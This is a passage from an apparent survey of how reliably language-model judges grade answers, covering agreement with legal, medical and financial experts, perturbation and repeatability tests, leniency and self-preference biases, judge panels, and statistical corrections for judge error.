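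The judge's scores correlated at 0.76 with the reviewers' average, and its pass-or-fail verdicts had a kappa of 0.60. Overall, it was as strict as the reviewers, and its scores typically differed from their average by 10.8 points. The highest and lowest of the three reviews were 23.9 points apart on average. If reviewers' scores are roughly normally distributed, a fourth reviewer would differ from the average of the other three by about 13 points, so the judge did at least as well as another person would.

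Judges agree less well with expert reviewers on answers written by models than on answers written by people. Nagl and colleagues applied the alternative annotator test to six judges, with an allowance of 0.15 for the judge's lower cost. On human-written answers, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 4.7 each won against three of the five reviewers, just enough to pass. On model-written answers, GPT-5.4-mini's winning rate fell to zero, and the other five judges also did worse than they had on human-written ones. GPT-5.4-mini's scores for model-written answers had a correlation of 0.64 with the reviewers' scores, and its scores for whether the answer reached the right result were among those that matched less closely.

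One possible reason is that the judge marks down answers that reach a result by a different route from the reference solution. Nagl and colleagues found some of the disagreement in such answers. Each reviewer had only 7 to 21 answers to compare, and the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.4-mini's winning rate on human-written answers runs from 0.15 to 0.95. But evaluators use judges mainly on model-written answers, so a pass on human-written ones is weak evidence that a judge is reliable for that use.

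In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) got a less favourable result. They gave GPT-5.4 the facts of 22 freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights and had it write a legal assessment of each, using three prompts. Three senior law students and three judge models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) then rated the assessments against the court's reasoning.

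The students and the judges ranked the three prompts in the same order. But on individual assessments, the judges' scores for comprehensiveness correlated only weakly with the students' average (0.16 to 0.33). The judges agreed with each other much more than the students did (0.41 versus 0.09, where 0 is chance). Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges are reliable but not valid. That is hard to establish because there was so little consensus among the students for the judges to match.

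Model judges have done better with more specific legal criteria. In *LexRubric* (2026), three legal experts and a model judge, Qwen3.6-27B, checked answers to 50 legal tasks against the same detailed rubrics. The judge agreed with the experts on 79% of the items, with a kappa of 0.589. The experts' work cost about $221.

### Medicine

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) tests models on health conversations. According to *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), it has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria written by physicians, such as a point the answer should mention or a mistake it should avoid. The judge, GPT-4.1, decides whether an answer meets each criterion.

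To check the judge, OpenAI collected 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) gives the main result as a *macro F1* of 0.709, about as high as the agreement between physicians. F1 for "met" combines the share of the judge's "met" verdicts that are right with the share of the criteria really met that it finds. Macro F1 is the average of this figure and the equivalent for "not met". Physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, so a judge that always answered "met" would have a macro F1 of about 0.44, the average of 0.87 for "met" and 0 for "not met".

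The physicians' verdicts cover only 34 criteria, which recur across many conversations. The benchmark has more than 48,000 criteria, mostly specific to one conversation, so the result doesn't show how well GPT-4.1 applies most of them.

*MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) compared five models on 6,853 of the HealthBench verdicts to find a judge for testing a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. The table covers the items on which the physicians agreed with each other, and the kappas are derived from Ren's other figures.

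| Judge | Raw agreement | True positive rate | True negative rate | Kappa |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Always "met" | 85.2% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 88.7% | 96.3% | 44.6% | 0.48 |
| Nemotron 253B | 87.4% | 92.9% | 55.3% | 0.49 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 81.6% | 84.0% | 67.9% | 0.42 |
| GPT-5-mini | 79.1% | 80.7% | 69.5% | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | 70.1% | 81.9% | 0.32 |

Three of the five judges had lower raw agreement with the physicians than a judge that always answered "met". Llama 4 Maverick had the highest raw agreement, but it missed more than half of the unmet criteria. Ren chose gpt-oss-120b because its overall share of "met" verdicts was closest to the physicians'. Nemotron had the highest kappa, and someone looking for dangerous omissions might prefer GPT-5, which caught the most failures but also rejected 30% of the criteria physicians considered met.

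GPT-5 was also stricter than physicians in *MedRealMM* (2026), a Chinese test based on online consultations with images. GPT-5 agreed with physicians less often about what an answer had done right than about what it had done wrong, with physicians more willing to give credit. Neither study shows whether GPT-5 identified real gaps or applied the criteria too literally.

*ClinConsensus* (2026) applied HealthBench's approach to Chinese medicine and checked its judges against two groups of physicians, 135 in all. On 82,500 held-out verdicts, its own trained judge had an average macro F1 of 0.826. GPT-5.1 reached 0.759 with a strict prompt, and Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, reached 0.777 without special training. For this kind of checking, examples of how physicians grade seem to help more than a more capable model does.

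### Professional work

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can do the work of 44 occupations, from nursing to property management. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average, and the results are often spreadsheets, slides or drawings. Experts in each occupation compared unlabelled work from a model and a human professional and chose the better one. A comparison took them over an hour, so OpenAI also built an automated grader from GPT-5 for the 220 tasks it made public.

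The grader agreed with an expert 65.7% of the time, and two experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time, counting a tie against a win as half an agreement. The five-point gap is larger than it looks, because two graders with the same overall habits would agree at least 50% of the time by chance. The grader achieved at most about three quarters of the agreement above chance that a second expert did (15.7 points out of 20.8).

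Agreement was lower on the work of OpenAI's more capable models, the work an evaluator there would most want to grade. Patwardhan and colleagues also excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader had no internet access, could run only Python and had trouble with sounds other than speech. They still recommend expert graders.

Some other tests of professional work give experts and judges a list of criteria, and judges usually do better on these tests. In *PRBench* (2025), two experts and several judges marked whether each criterion was present in answers to 101 tasks. *FinResearchBench II* (2026) and *ICBCBench* (2026) had experts and judges grade long financial reports. *FrontierFinance* (2026) covers longer tasks, such as building a financial model.

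| Test | Measure | Judge and expert | Two experts |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| PRBench, GPT-4.1 as judge | Kappa | 0.605 | 0.589 |
| FinResearchBench II | Kappa | 0.694 | 0.622 |
| ICBCBench | Rank correlation | 0.643 | 0.638 |
| GDPval | Agreement | 65.7% | 70.8% |
| FrontierFinance | Correlation | 0.627 | 0.965 |

The figures are comparable only within a row. In the FrontierFinance row, the last column compares trained human graders with a lead expert. They agreed almost perfectly once they had a rubric, but the judge's agreement was much lower with the same rubric.

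### What separates good cases from bad

Explicit criteria make the clearest difference to how well judges agree with experts. Without the rubric, the correlation between the FrontierFinance judge and the experts was only 0.204. A rubric replaces a question about overall quality, which needs professional judgement, with smaller questions about what the answer contains. PRBench uses criteria of this kind, while in GDPval judges choose between two pieces of work, which may be why judges matched experts on PRBench but fell short on GDPval.

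But the criteria have to come from someone who knows what matters. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying a rubric without using human labels made judges agree more with each other but no more with people. Similarly, when a model rewrote the rubric for harmful requests in the RAND study (metaprompting), GPT-4.1's error more than quadrupled. A judge may also be good at checking whether an answer is complete but poor at checking whether the treatment is safe. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison of five judges with clinicians in which even the best judge reproduced the clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria.

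A reference answer seems to narrow the gap between weaker and stronger judges. When answering part of the BenGER exam, GPT-5.4-mini scored 58.6 out of 100 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 68.3. But given the reference solution, GPT-5.4-mini judged human-written answers at least as well as Gemini did. A reference is not enough if the scale is vague, though. The judges of the human rights cases could compare each step with the court's reasoning, but had to rate how "comprehensive" it was from 1 to 5, and nearly all the students' ratings were near the top.

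A judge's ability to do the task matters most when it has to supply the knowledge itself. With the single rubric, the five models in the RAND study had similar errors on school essays, from 0.119 to 0.136. On the biology answers, the errors ranged from 0.120 for GPT-4.1 to 0.263 for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Checking one point at a time removed most of Haiku's disadvantage, so explicit criteria can partly make up for missing knowledge. Greater ability doesn't guarantee closer agreement with experts, as GPT-5's strictness on HealthBench shows. None of these studies varied the criteria, the reference and the judge's ability on the same answers, so how much each contributes is hard to tell.

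### When experts disagree too

Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed about 22.5% of the HealthBench items. A judge can't match two physicians who give different verdicts, and Borgohain and Mariathas argue that GPT-4.1's macro F1 of 0.709 probably reflects this disagreement more than any weakness in the judge.

This is a good defence when individual experts vary but their average is reliable. In BenGER, individual reviews differed widely, but their average had an estimated reliability of 0.84, where 1 is perfect. A perfect judge would therefore be expected to have a correlation of about 0.92 with that average, the square root of 0.84. GPT-5.4-mini's correlation of 0.76 was below this maximum but about what another reviewer would achieve, so it can reasonably stand in for a reviewer, at least on human-written answers.

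The human rights study is different, because the students' ratings had so little in common. Their agreement on comprehensiveness was 0.09, and a standard formula gives the reliability of an average of three such ratings:

3 × 0.09 / (1 + 2 × 0.09) ≈ 0.23

Even a perfect judge would therefore have a correlation of only about 0.48 with the students' average. A fourth student could expect about 0.14, less than any of the three judges achieved. These figures are rough because the agreement measure is also lowered when some students are stricter than others, which a rank correlation ignores. Still, the study can't show that the judges were worse than people, nor can it show that they were good, because matching ratings this noisy proves very little. The labels are too weak to test a judge on individual assessments, although averaging over many cases was enough to rank the three prompts.

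Disagreement among experts can't explain a judge's errors where the experts agree. The human graders in FrontierFinance had a correlation of 0.965 with the lead expert, so the judge's 0.627 reflects its own errors. Ren's results leave out every item that divided the physicians, yet GPT-5 still disagreed with them on 28% of the remaining items and gpt-oss-120b on 18%. This suggests that Borgohain and Mariathas are too generous to judges in general, although Ren didn't test GPT-4.1 itself.

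Physicians disagreed on 28% of the items where the conversation left out information or was ambiguous, but on only 13% of those with genuine medical uncertainty, the same rate as for items with no uncertainty. Better questions could therefore remove some of the disagreement. However, missing information explains only about 3% of the variation, and most of the rest remains unexplained. Nearly all the items had just two physicians, so when they disagreed there was usually no majority verdict.

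Even a judge that agrees with experts as often as they agree with each other may not be a safe replacement. Experts make different mistakes, which partly cancel out when an evaluator averages their scores, whereas judges tend to make the same ones. On ICBCBench's financial reports, two experts' scores differed by 15.4 points on average, but two judges' scores differed by only 5.8. The judges may have been more consistent because they are more accurate or because they share blind spots. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, compared judges with one another to narrow down the candidates for grading a dental hygiene coach. They still plan to have experts check the results because judges that agree may share blind spots.

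Judges that match the experts' agreement rate can still give the same model different scores. *MeditronFO* (2026) tested Gemma 4 31B as a HealthBench judge and measured a macro F1 of 0.698 against physicians, who reached 0.672 against each other. OpenAI's own judge also matches physicians by this measure. Yet Gemma scored gpt-oss-120b 6.9 points higher than OpenAI's judge did on the full benchmark, and 11.6 points higher on its hardest questions.

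## Experiments on what changes a judge's score

Agreement studies measure how often a judge and a person differ. Experiments can get closer to explaining why the judge gave its verdict. The researcher keeps the quality of an answer the same, changes one other feature and checks whether the verdict changes. For example, if a judge gives a 3 to an explanation of why bread goes stale, it should give the same score after the researcher adds blank lines between the sentences.

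A judge that gave every answer a 3 would pass this test, so researchers also make the answer worse, for example by replacing the right cause with a wrong one, and check whether the score falls.

### Altering the answer

Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, describe RAND software that runs both kinds of test on any judge. GPT-4o-mini rewrites each answer, and Gemini 3 Pro checks that the rewrite does what it should. A person can then accept, edit or reject it. The main changes are:

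- Formatting: extra blank lines, extra spaces or indentation, with the same words.
- Paraphrase: different words with the same meaning.
- Length: a longer or shorter version with the same facts.
- Reversed correctness: a version on the same topic that should get the opposite verdict.

The harness also shows the judge identical copies of an answer, to measure how it does when nothing has changed.

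The researchers tested four judges on school essays graded from 1 to 6, on answers to harmful requests from HarmBench, and on answers from FORTRESS, which tests for misuse that threatens national security or public safety. This table gives the share of verdicts that matched the expected one, averaged over the four judges. The formatting row combines three tests.

| Change | Essays | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
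|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 38% | 68% | 83% |
| Formatting | 43% | 56% | 78% |
| Paraphrase | 60% | 72% | 58% |
| Longer | 43% | 77% | 65% |
| Shorter | 48% | – | 73% |
| Reversed correctness | – | 63% | 50% |

Dev and colleagues conclude that changes in formatting disrupt judges' scoring more than changes in wording. The comparison with unaltered answers supports this only on HarmBench. On FORTRESS, paraphrasing reduced accuracy much more than formatting changes did. On the essays, judges were slightly more accurate with altered formatting than with unaltered essays, so the formatting changes can't explain most of their errors there. To be counted as correct, a judge must match the exact grade on a six-point scale, which is hard even with the original essay.

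The last row is more worrying because the judges gave the expected verdict on only half of the reversed FORTRESS answers, no better than guessing on a yes-or-no question.

The fourth benchmark, AgentHarm, consists of records of AI agents carrying out harmful tasks. The software edited 16 records to break the rubric and 16 to meet it. The next table gives each judge's average result on all four benchmarks.

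| Judge | Essays | HarmBench | FORTRESS | AgentHarm |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 53% | 74% | 79% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 48% | 62% | 70% | 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53% | 62% | 63% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Opus 4.5 on AgentHarm) | 37% | 61% | 69% | 81% |

Llama 4 Maverick did best or close to best throughout, at about a twentieth of Claude Sonnet 4.5's cost per point of accuracy. But most tests used only about ten answers, so a single answer could move a judge's result by ten points, and the order of the four judges could easily change with a larger sample. The AgentHarm results do show that two equally accurate judges can make opposite errors. Claude Opus 4.5 missed 5 of the 16 inserted violations and wrongly faulted 1 corrected record, while Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 2 and wrongly faulted 4.

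In larger samples, order and length affect better judges less. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested eight judges on LLMBar, a set of 419 answer pairs designed to be tricky. Reversing the order changed 32% of verdicts for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, and 12% to 15% for four MiniMax models. A measure of bias towards answers padded with meaningless text was 0.55 for the Qwen model and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models. Among the MiniMax models, though, the newest changed its verdict most often, on 14.7% of the pairs. Order also affected Norman and colleagues' 21 judges to widely varying degrees, so evaluators still have to check the judge they use.

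### Altering the judge's instructions

Small changes to a judge's prompt can also change the result. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, added typos or line breaks to judges' prompts, or replaced some words with synonyms. They estimated each item's quality with a statistical model from educational testing, then measured how much the spread of quality among items with the same score varied between prompts. They considered variation below 10% acceptable. When seven judges rated summaries on four criteria, 11 of the 28 combinations of judge and criterion met this standard. On chatbot conversations, no more than 3 of 35 did.

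The choice of scale also matters, even when the scales are mathematically equivalent. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six model judges and 12 graduate students score the same 150 items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100. Fractions were allowed, so a 3.5 out of 5 could become a 7 out of 10. They compared the average human score with the average model score, using a measure of agreement that also falls when one group scores higher overall and equals 1 when the scores are identical.

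| Scale | Agreement between people and models | Average difference, as a share of the scale |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

Li and colleagues recommend the 0-to-5 scale, but its advantage is small, and on MT-bench questions agreement was highest with the 0-to-10 scale. The poor overall result of the 0-to-10 scale may also be partly due to the human raters, since the six male students agreed with each other less on it (0.836) than on the 0-to-5 scale (0.904).

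The stronger finding is that judges were less consistent across scales when they scored open-ended answers. After the researchers converted all the scores to a common scale, each judge's scores for the similarity of two sentences were nearly the same on all three scales, with an average agreement of about 0.94. For MT-bench answers, the average was only 0.74, and Mistral 7B's agreement was 0.48. Scores for open-ended answers on different scales are therefore hard to compare, even after conversion.

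### Asking the same judge again

Judges may also give different verdicts on the same input. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open-weight judges three times on the same items. They measured each judge's agreement with itself using Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On MT-bench, alpha was 0.27 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.51 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.56 for Qwen3-32B. Qwen gave the same verdict all three times on only 61% of the pairs.

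Norman and colleagues found much better repeatability on MT-bench. Different settings may explain part of this, especially the *temperature*, which controls how random the choice of each word is. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. At a temperature of 1, an average of 13.3% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on a pair went against the majority, as did 13.9% of GPT-4.1-mini's. At a temperature of 0, these figures fell to 2.8% and 7.9%.

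On 14 of the 29 pairs, only about 3% of the verdicts went against the majority, while on the other 15, 24% did. Yagubyan had deliberately chosen answers of similar quality, and when the judges scored them separately, the average gap was less than 0.4 points out of 10. When they had to pick a winner, the judges often chose one that their own scores barely supported. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases, although some of these close verdicts might have changed anyway.

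The majority verdict needed 11 runs to match the 50-run verdict 95% of the time. Even 50 runs weren't enough for the 15 difficult pairs. Recording such a pair as a tie makes more sense than collecting more votes.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* also reports that GPT-4o-mini preferred the first answer on 72% of questions. But GPT-4o-mini had written all the answers labelled "A", so the study can't separate a preference for the first position from a preference for its own writing.

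More recent judges still change some verdicts between runs at a temperature of 0. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) ran four judges ten times on Google's cloud platform. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 user requests, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 4.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5% to 10%. The likely cause is that cloud providers process many requests together, which can slightly alter the calculations, but the study didn't test this.

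Much of this noise cancels out over hundreds of questions. Gemini ranked ten models ten times, and the top three, the top five and all other such groups contained the same models each time. With the two Sonnet judges, the top three or top five differed in about half of the pairs of runs.

### Passing bad answers

Repeating a test won't help if a judge misses the same faults every time. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) at the National University of Singapore had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then had each model judge the feedback from all 14. The judges recognised over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Raw agreement can hide such leniency when most answers are good.

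Taking a majority vote of the 14 judges reduced the largest error in estimating a model's quality only from 17.6% to 14.8%, according to *Mitigating the Agreeableness Bias in LLM Judge Evaluations*, the research centre AICET's own account of the study. Rejecting an answer if at least four judges objected, which the researchers call a *minority veto*, reduced the error to 2.8%.

A simple calculation shows why the veto works. Suppose each of the 14 judges objects to 25% of bad answers and 4% of good ones, and their errors are independent. A majority (at least eight judges) would reject only about 1% of the bad answers. A veto by any four judges would reject 48% of the bad answers and 0.2% of the good ones. Real judges' errors aren't independent, so the best threshold has to be found using answers that people have labelled.

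The researchers reduced the largest error further, to 1.2%, by statistically correcting for each judge's error rates. The correction used human labels for five models' feedback, which took about 200 hours of work. Only six models' feedback had such labels, so this is a narrow test of how well the correction works on a new model.

Newer judges are often lenient too. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges on records of AI agents using computers, and most accepted nearly every attempt, including failed ones. Passing unfinished tasks was every judge's most common error and made up two thirds of all errors. GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku were stricter, but they rejected more of the successful attempts.

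*LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) used judges to look for faulty pairs in BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which one sentence should be grammatical and the other not. A panel of three models agreed with people on 95% of the pairs but found only 11% of the faulty ones. When models rated each sentence separately, they found more faults but raised many false alarms. GPT-6 Luna found 38% of the faulty pairs, and only 9% of the pairs it flagged were faulty.

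Some judges are too strict when they have a reference answer or detailed rubric to check against. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) gave a judge the official answers to legal questions. The judge failed 97% of the answers that people considered incorrect, but also 15% of those they considered correct, often because an answer was accurate but not specific enough. GPT-5 was similarly strict with the physicians' criteria in HealthBench. But Llama 4 Maverick failed to flag more than half of the unmet criteria in that benchmark, so a detailed rubric doesn't always prevent leniency.

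### Favouring its own answers

*Self-preference* is harder to measure than leniency, because a judge that picks its own answer may be choosing correctly. If the judge is a stronger model than its competitor, its answers should often be better. To show favouritism, a study needs an independent measure of which answer is better.

Early work linked self-preference bias to recognition. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that models could recognise their own writing and tended to prefer it, according to *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026). But a model may not need to recognise its work to favour it. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that judges gave higher ratings to text with low *perplexity*, meaning the model can easily predict its words. A model's own writing usually has low perplexity, and so does other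 writing in a similar style.

*Beyond the Surface* (2025) used independent reference verdicts to separate a judge's favouritism towards its own answers from the quality of those answers. A judge that scores its own answer two points above a rival's shows evidence of self-preference if the reference rates the two answers equal, but not if the reference has the same two-point gap. With this correction, some of the high marks that Qwen2.5-72B gave its own answers turned out to be deserved. Larger models showed less self-preference than smaller ones.

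Yang, Hu and colleagues avoided using human reference verdicts by comparing answers of roughly equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 everyday questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which weren't among the 20, scored every answer from 0 to 10, and the researchers treated two answers as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points. Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against equally good ones from other models, seeing each pair in both orders. A choice counted as self-preference only if the judge picked its own answer both times.

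The researchers compared this rate with a baseline, for which they gave the same judge equally good answers from two other models, picked one of them in advance and counted how often the judge chose it in both orders. The bias is the difference between the two rates.

| Judge | Chose its own answer | Baseline | Bias |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 0.741 | 0.434 | 0.307 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.566 | 0.341 | 0.226 |
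| Gemma-3-27B | 0.568 | 0.416 | 0.152 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 0.395 | 0.371 | 0.024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.193 | 0.422 | −0.229 |

Eight of the 20 models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three were close to neutral. Across all 20, a model's ability had no clear relation to its bias. There is also little sign that newer releases are less biased. DeepSeek-V3-0324 was nearly neutral, but its successor V3.2 had the second-largest bias in the study. Some of the other scores mean little, because seven models failed a basic test of choosing the better answer when the difference was large, and four of those did little better than guessing.

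Subtracting the baseline can't remove a judge's general preferences for length and style, although the paper claims it does. Either answer in a pair of outside answers is equally likely to be the one picked in advance, so the baseline comes to about half the share of pairs on which the judge gives the same verdict in both orders, whatever the judge's preferences. A judge that likes long answers and also writes them will still appear to favour itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5's negative score could likewise mean that it prefers a style different from its own.

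The answers treated as equal may also differ in quality. GPT-5's and Gemini's scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the 0.25-point margin. In a check on deliberately difficult cases, three human experts agreed with the automated method on 80% of pairs about whether the two answers were equally good. The study is good evidence that many judges favour or penalise their own answers, but not that they do so because the answers are their own.

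The researchers also tried to reduce the bias by having the judge choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The answer that won on most of these won overall. This reduced the bias of four models by an average of 31.5%. Most of the gain came from LongCat, whose bias fell by 70%, while the other three improved by less than 20% on average. Asking the judge to explain its reasoning first sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

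A judge may also favour models that learned from it. Developers often train a new model on text written by an existing one, and the new model can pick up the older one's style. If the older model later judges the new one, it may reward that style, a problem known as *preference leakage*. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes three cases, in which the judge and the model that wrote the training text are the same model, one is descended from the other, or both belong to the same family.

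Researchers could test for preference leakage, in which a judge favours models trained on its own answers, by training two copies of one model, one on GPT's answers and the other on Claude's. If GPT and Claude then judged both copies and each preferred the one trained on its own answers, quality alone couldn't explain both results. Outside such experiments, preference leakage is hard to detect because most developers don't disclose what they trained their models on. Yang, Hu and colleagues didn't separate a judge's preference for its own answers from favouritism towards other models in its family.

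### Swapping, repeating and mixing judges

Judging each pair in both orders is the most dependable common remedy, but it corrects only position bias. A judge that gives higher scores to long answers or to its own style will usually do so in both orders.

Running the same judge several times helps a little. Haldar and Hockenmaier found that taking the majority answer from three runs raised accuracy in spotting factual errors in summaries by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points. They also warn that turning off randomness reduces accuracy, but the drop they measured was at most 0.7 points, no larger than the typical variation between runs.

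Repeated votes add so little because a judge tends to make the same mistakes each time. Yang, Hou and Yang measured how strongly the errors of repeated runs were correlated, on a scale where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. For the Qwen3 judges, the correlation *ρ* was 0.94 to 0.97. A standard formula gives the number of independent votes that *K* correlated ones are worth:

K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

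Five votes with a correlation of 0.95 are equivalent to 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.95) ≈ 1.04 independent votes. Consistent with this, going from one vote to five raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. The MiniMax judges had correlations of about 0.7, so five votes are equivalent to about 1.3 independent ones.

Panels with judges from different developers should do better, since their errors have less in common. *LLM-FACETS* (2026) cites an earlier study in which a mixed panel of smaller models outperformed a single large judge for as little as one-seventh of the cost. More recently, Yang, Hou and Yang found that mixed panels still did worse than they would if their errors were independent, and in RAND's tests on agent records, the best panel of three only equalled the best single judge.

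*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared the median verdict of a panel of three language models with the most accurate single judge on several sets of answers. The panel never did better and was up to 12.8 points worse. The comparison favors the single judge, because the researchers chose that judge using the same answers they tested on. An evaluator who doesn't know which judge is best may still prefer a panel, to avoid relying on the worst one.

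A mixed panel can also limit self-preference, since the other judges can outvote one that favours its own developer's model. Leaving that judge out is simpler where possible. But how strict a panel is depends on its members. In *Privacy Washing* (2026), three judges looked for contradictions in the same privacy policies. Anthropic's model reported them in 13.0% of cases, OpenAI's in 16.4% and Google's in 6.5%.

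Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* that Google's guidance recommends running at least two different models and comparing their verdicts. Disagreement between the models is a useful sign that a person should check the answer, but agreement is weaker evidence that the verdict is right. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* also tested a cheaper kind of grading model, which made 84 errors with high confidence. The panel of three language models gave the same wrong answer on 73 of them.

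## What a judge's errors do to a measured score

The result of an evaluation is usually an average, such as the share of answers that the judge passed. Wrong passes and wrong fails cancel out in this average. But if the judge wrongly fails more answers than it wrongly passes, the score will be too low, and grading more answers won't correct it. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, work out how large this *judge bias* can be and how many human labels an evaluator needs to remove it.

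They describe a pass-or-fail test with three numbers. The target's true score, *b*, is the share of its answers that are right according to the human labels. The judge has a true positive rate, *p*, and a true negative rate, *q*. Its reported score combines the right answers and the wrong answers that it passes:

reported score = bp + (1 − b)(1 − q)

The judge bias is the reported score minus the true one, which equals the share of answers wrongly passed minus the share wrongly failed:

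judge bias = (1 − b)(1 − q) − b(1 − p)

Suppose the target is right 90% of the time, and the judge passes 92% of the right answers and fails 50% of the wrong ones. For 1,000 answers, this gives:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Right answers** | 828 | 72 | 900 |
| **Wrong answers** | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| **Total** | 878 | 122 | 1,000 |

The judge reports 87.8%, so its bias is −2.2 percentage points. (Its raw agreement with people is also 87.8%, but only because it happens to pass exactly half of the wrong answers.)

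With the same error rates, the judge would have a different bias for a different target:

| True score | Reported score | Judge bias |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 71.0% | +21.0 |
| 70% | 79.4% | +9.4 |
| 90% | 87.8% | −2.2 |
| 100% | 92.0% | −8.0 |

A judge wrongly passes more answers from a weak target and wrongly fails more from a strong one, so the measured gap between them is smaller than the true gap, though their order stays correct. The measured gap is the true gap multiplied by *p* + *q* − 1, where *p* is the share of right answers the judge passes and *q* is the share of wrong answers it fails. Here that factor, which statisticians call Youden's J, is 0.42, so a true gap of 20 points shrinks to 8.4. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to whether the answer is right.

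### Why high agreement can still give the wrong order

The order of the targets can change when the judge's error rates differ between them. A judge with 85% agreement misjudges 15% of the answers. The score is 15 points too high if the judge wrongly passes all of these, and 15 points too low if it wrongly fails them all. A target with a true score of 80% could get 65%, while one with a true score of 51% gets 66%. Agreement of 85% guarantees the right order only for targets more than 30 points apart. Leading models often differ by only a few points, and Dorner and colleagues calculate that ranking them safely on agreement alone would require agreement above 99% for every model.

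How close a real judge comes to this worst case depends on whether its errors follow a pattern. On MMLU, Dorner and colleagues used a judge model's own answers as the answer key. Llama 3 70B, which gets 79% of the questions right, ranked the ten best models far from their correct order. A simulated judge that was right only 60% of the time, but made its errors at random, ranked the models almost perfectly.

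Real judges did worse because a better model tends to get right some of the questions that the judge gets wrong, and the judge then marks it down. On yes-or-no questions, this can reverse the ranking completely. If several models all correctly answer every question the judge gets right, and differ only in how many of the judge's mistakes they avoid, the best model will get the lowest score.

### Correcting for known error rates

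Medical researchers face the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In 1978 Rogan and Gladen published a correction that solves the formula for the true score:

true score = (reported score + q − 1) / (p + q − 1)

In the example, this recovers the right figure:

(0.878 + 0.5 − 1) / (0.92 + 0.5 − 1) = 0.378 / 0.42 = 0.90

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies this correction to GPT-5.4's judgements of whether different reviewers' comments on a scientific paper were similar. On 164 labelled pairs of comments, the model correctly identified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones. It then classified 65,704 pairs. At these error rates, the correction would reduce a raw figure of 5% similar pairs to about 2%, because most of the pairs classified as similar would actually be dissimilar.

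Evaluators have to estimate *p* and *q* from answers that people have labelled, and dividing by a small J magnifies any error in the estimates. In the example, a random sample of 100 answers would contain only about 10 wrong ones. If the judge rejected six of these instead of five, the corrected score would be 91.9%, and if it rejected four, 86.9%. With all sampling error included, the corrected score has a standard error of about 7.2 points, even with unlimited judge scores. The share of right answers among the 100 human labels has a standard error of only 3.0 points, so the evaluator would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the judge and using the human labels alone.

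Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive how good a judge must be for the correction to beat human labels alone. If *p* and *q* are equal, both must be at least 85% when the target is right half the time, and about 93% when it is right 90% of the time. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. GPT-4.1-mini met the requirement on AlpacaEval, an easier test.

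The Rogan–Gladen correction works even when the share of right answers differs between the labelled set and the test set, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both. In Lee and colleagues' simulation, the true score was 50% in the test set and ranged from 25% to 75% in the labelled set. Of the five estimates they compared, only the Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed unbiased.

### Combining judge scores with human labels

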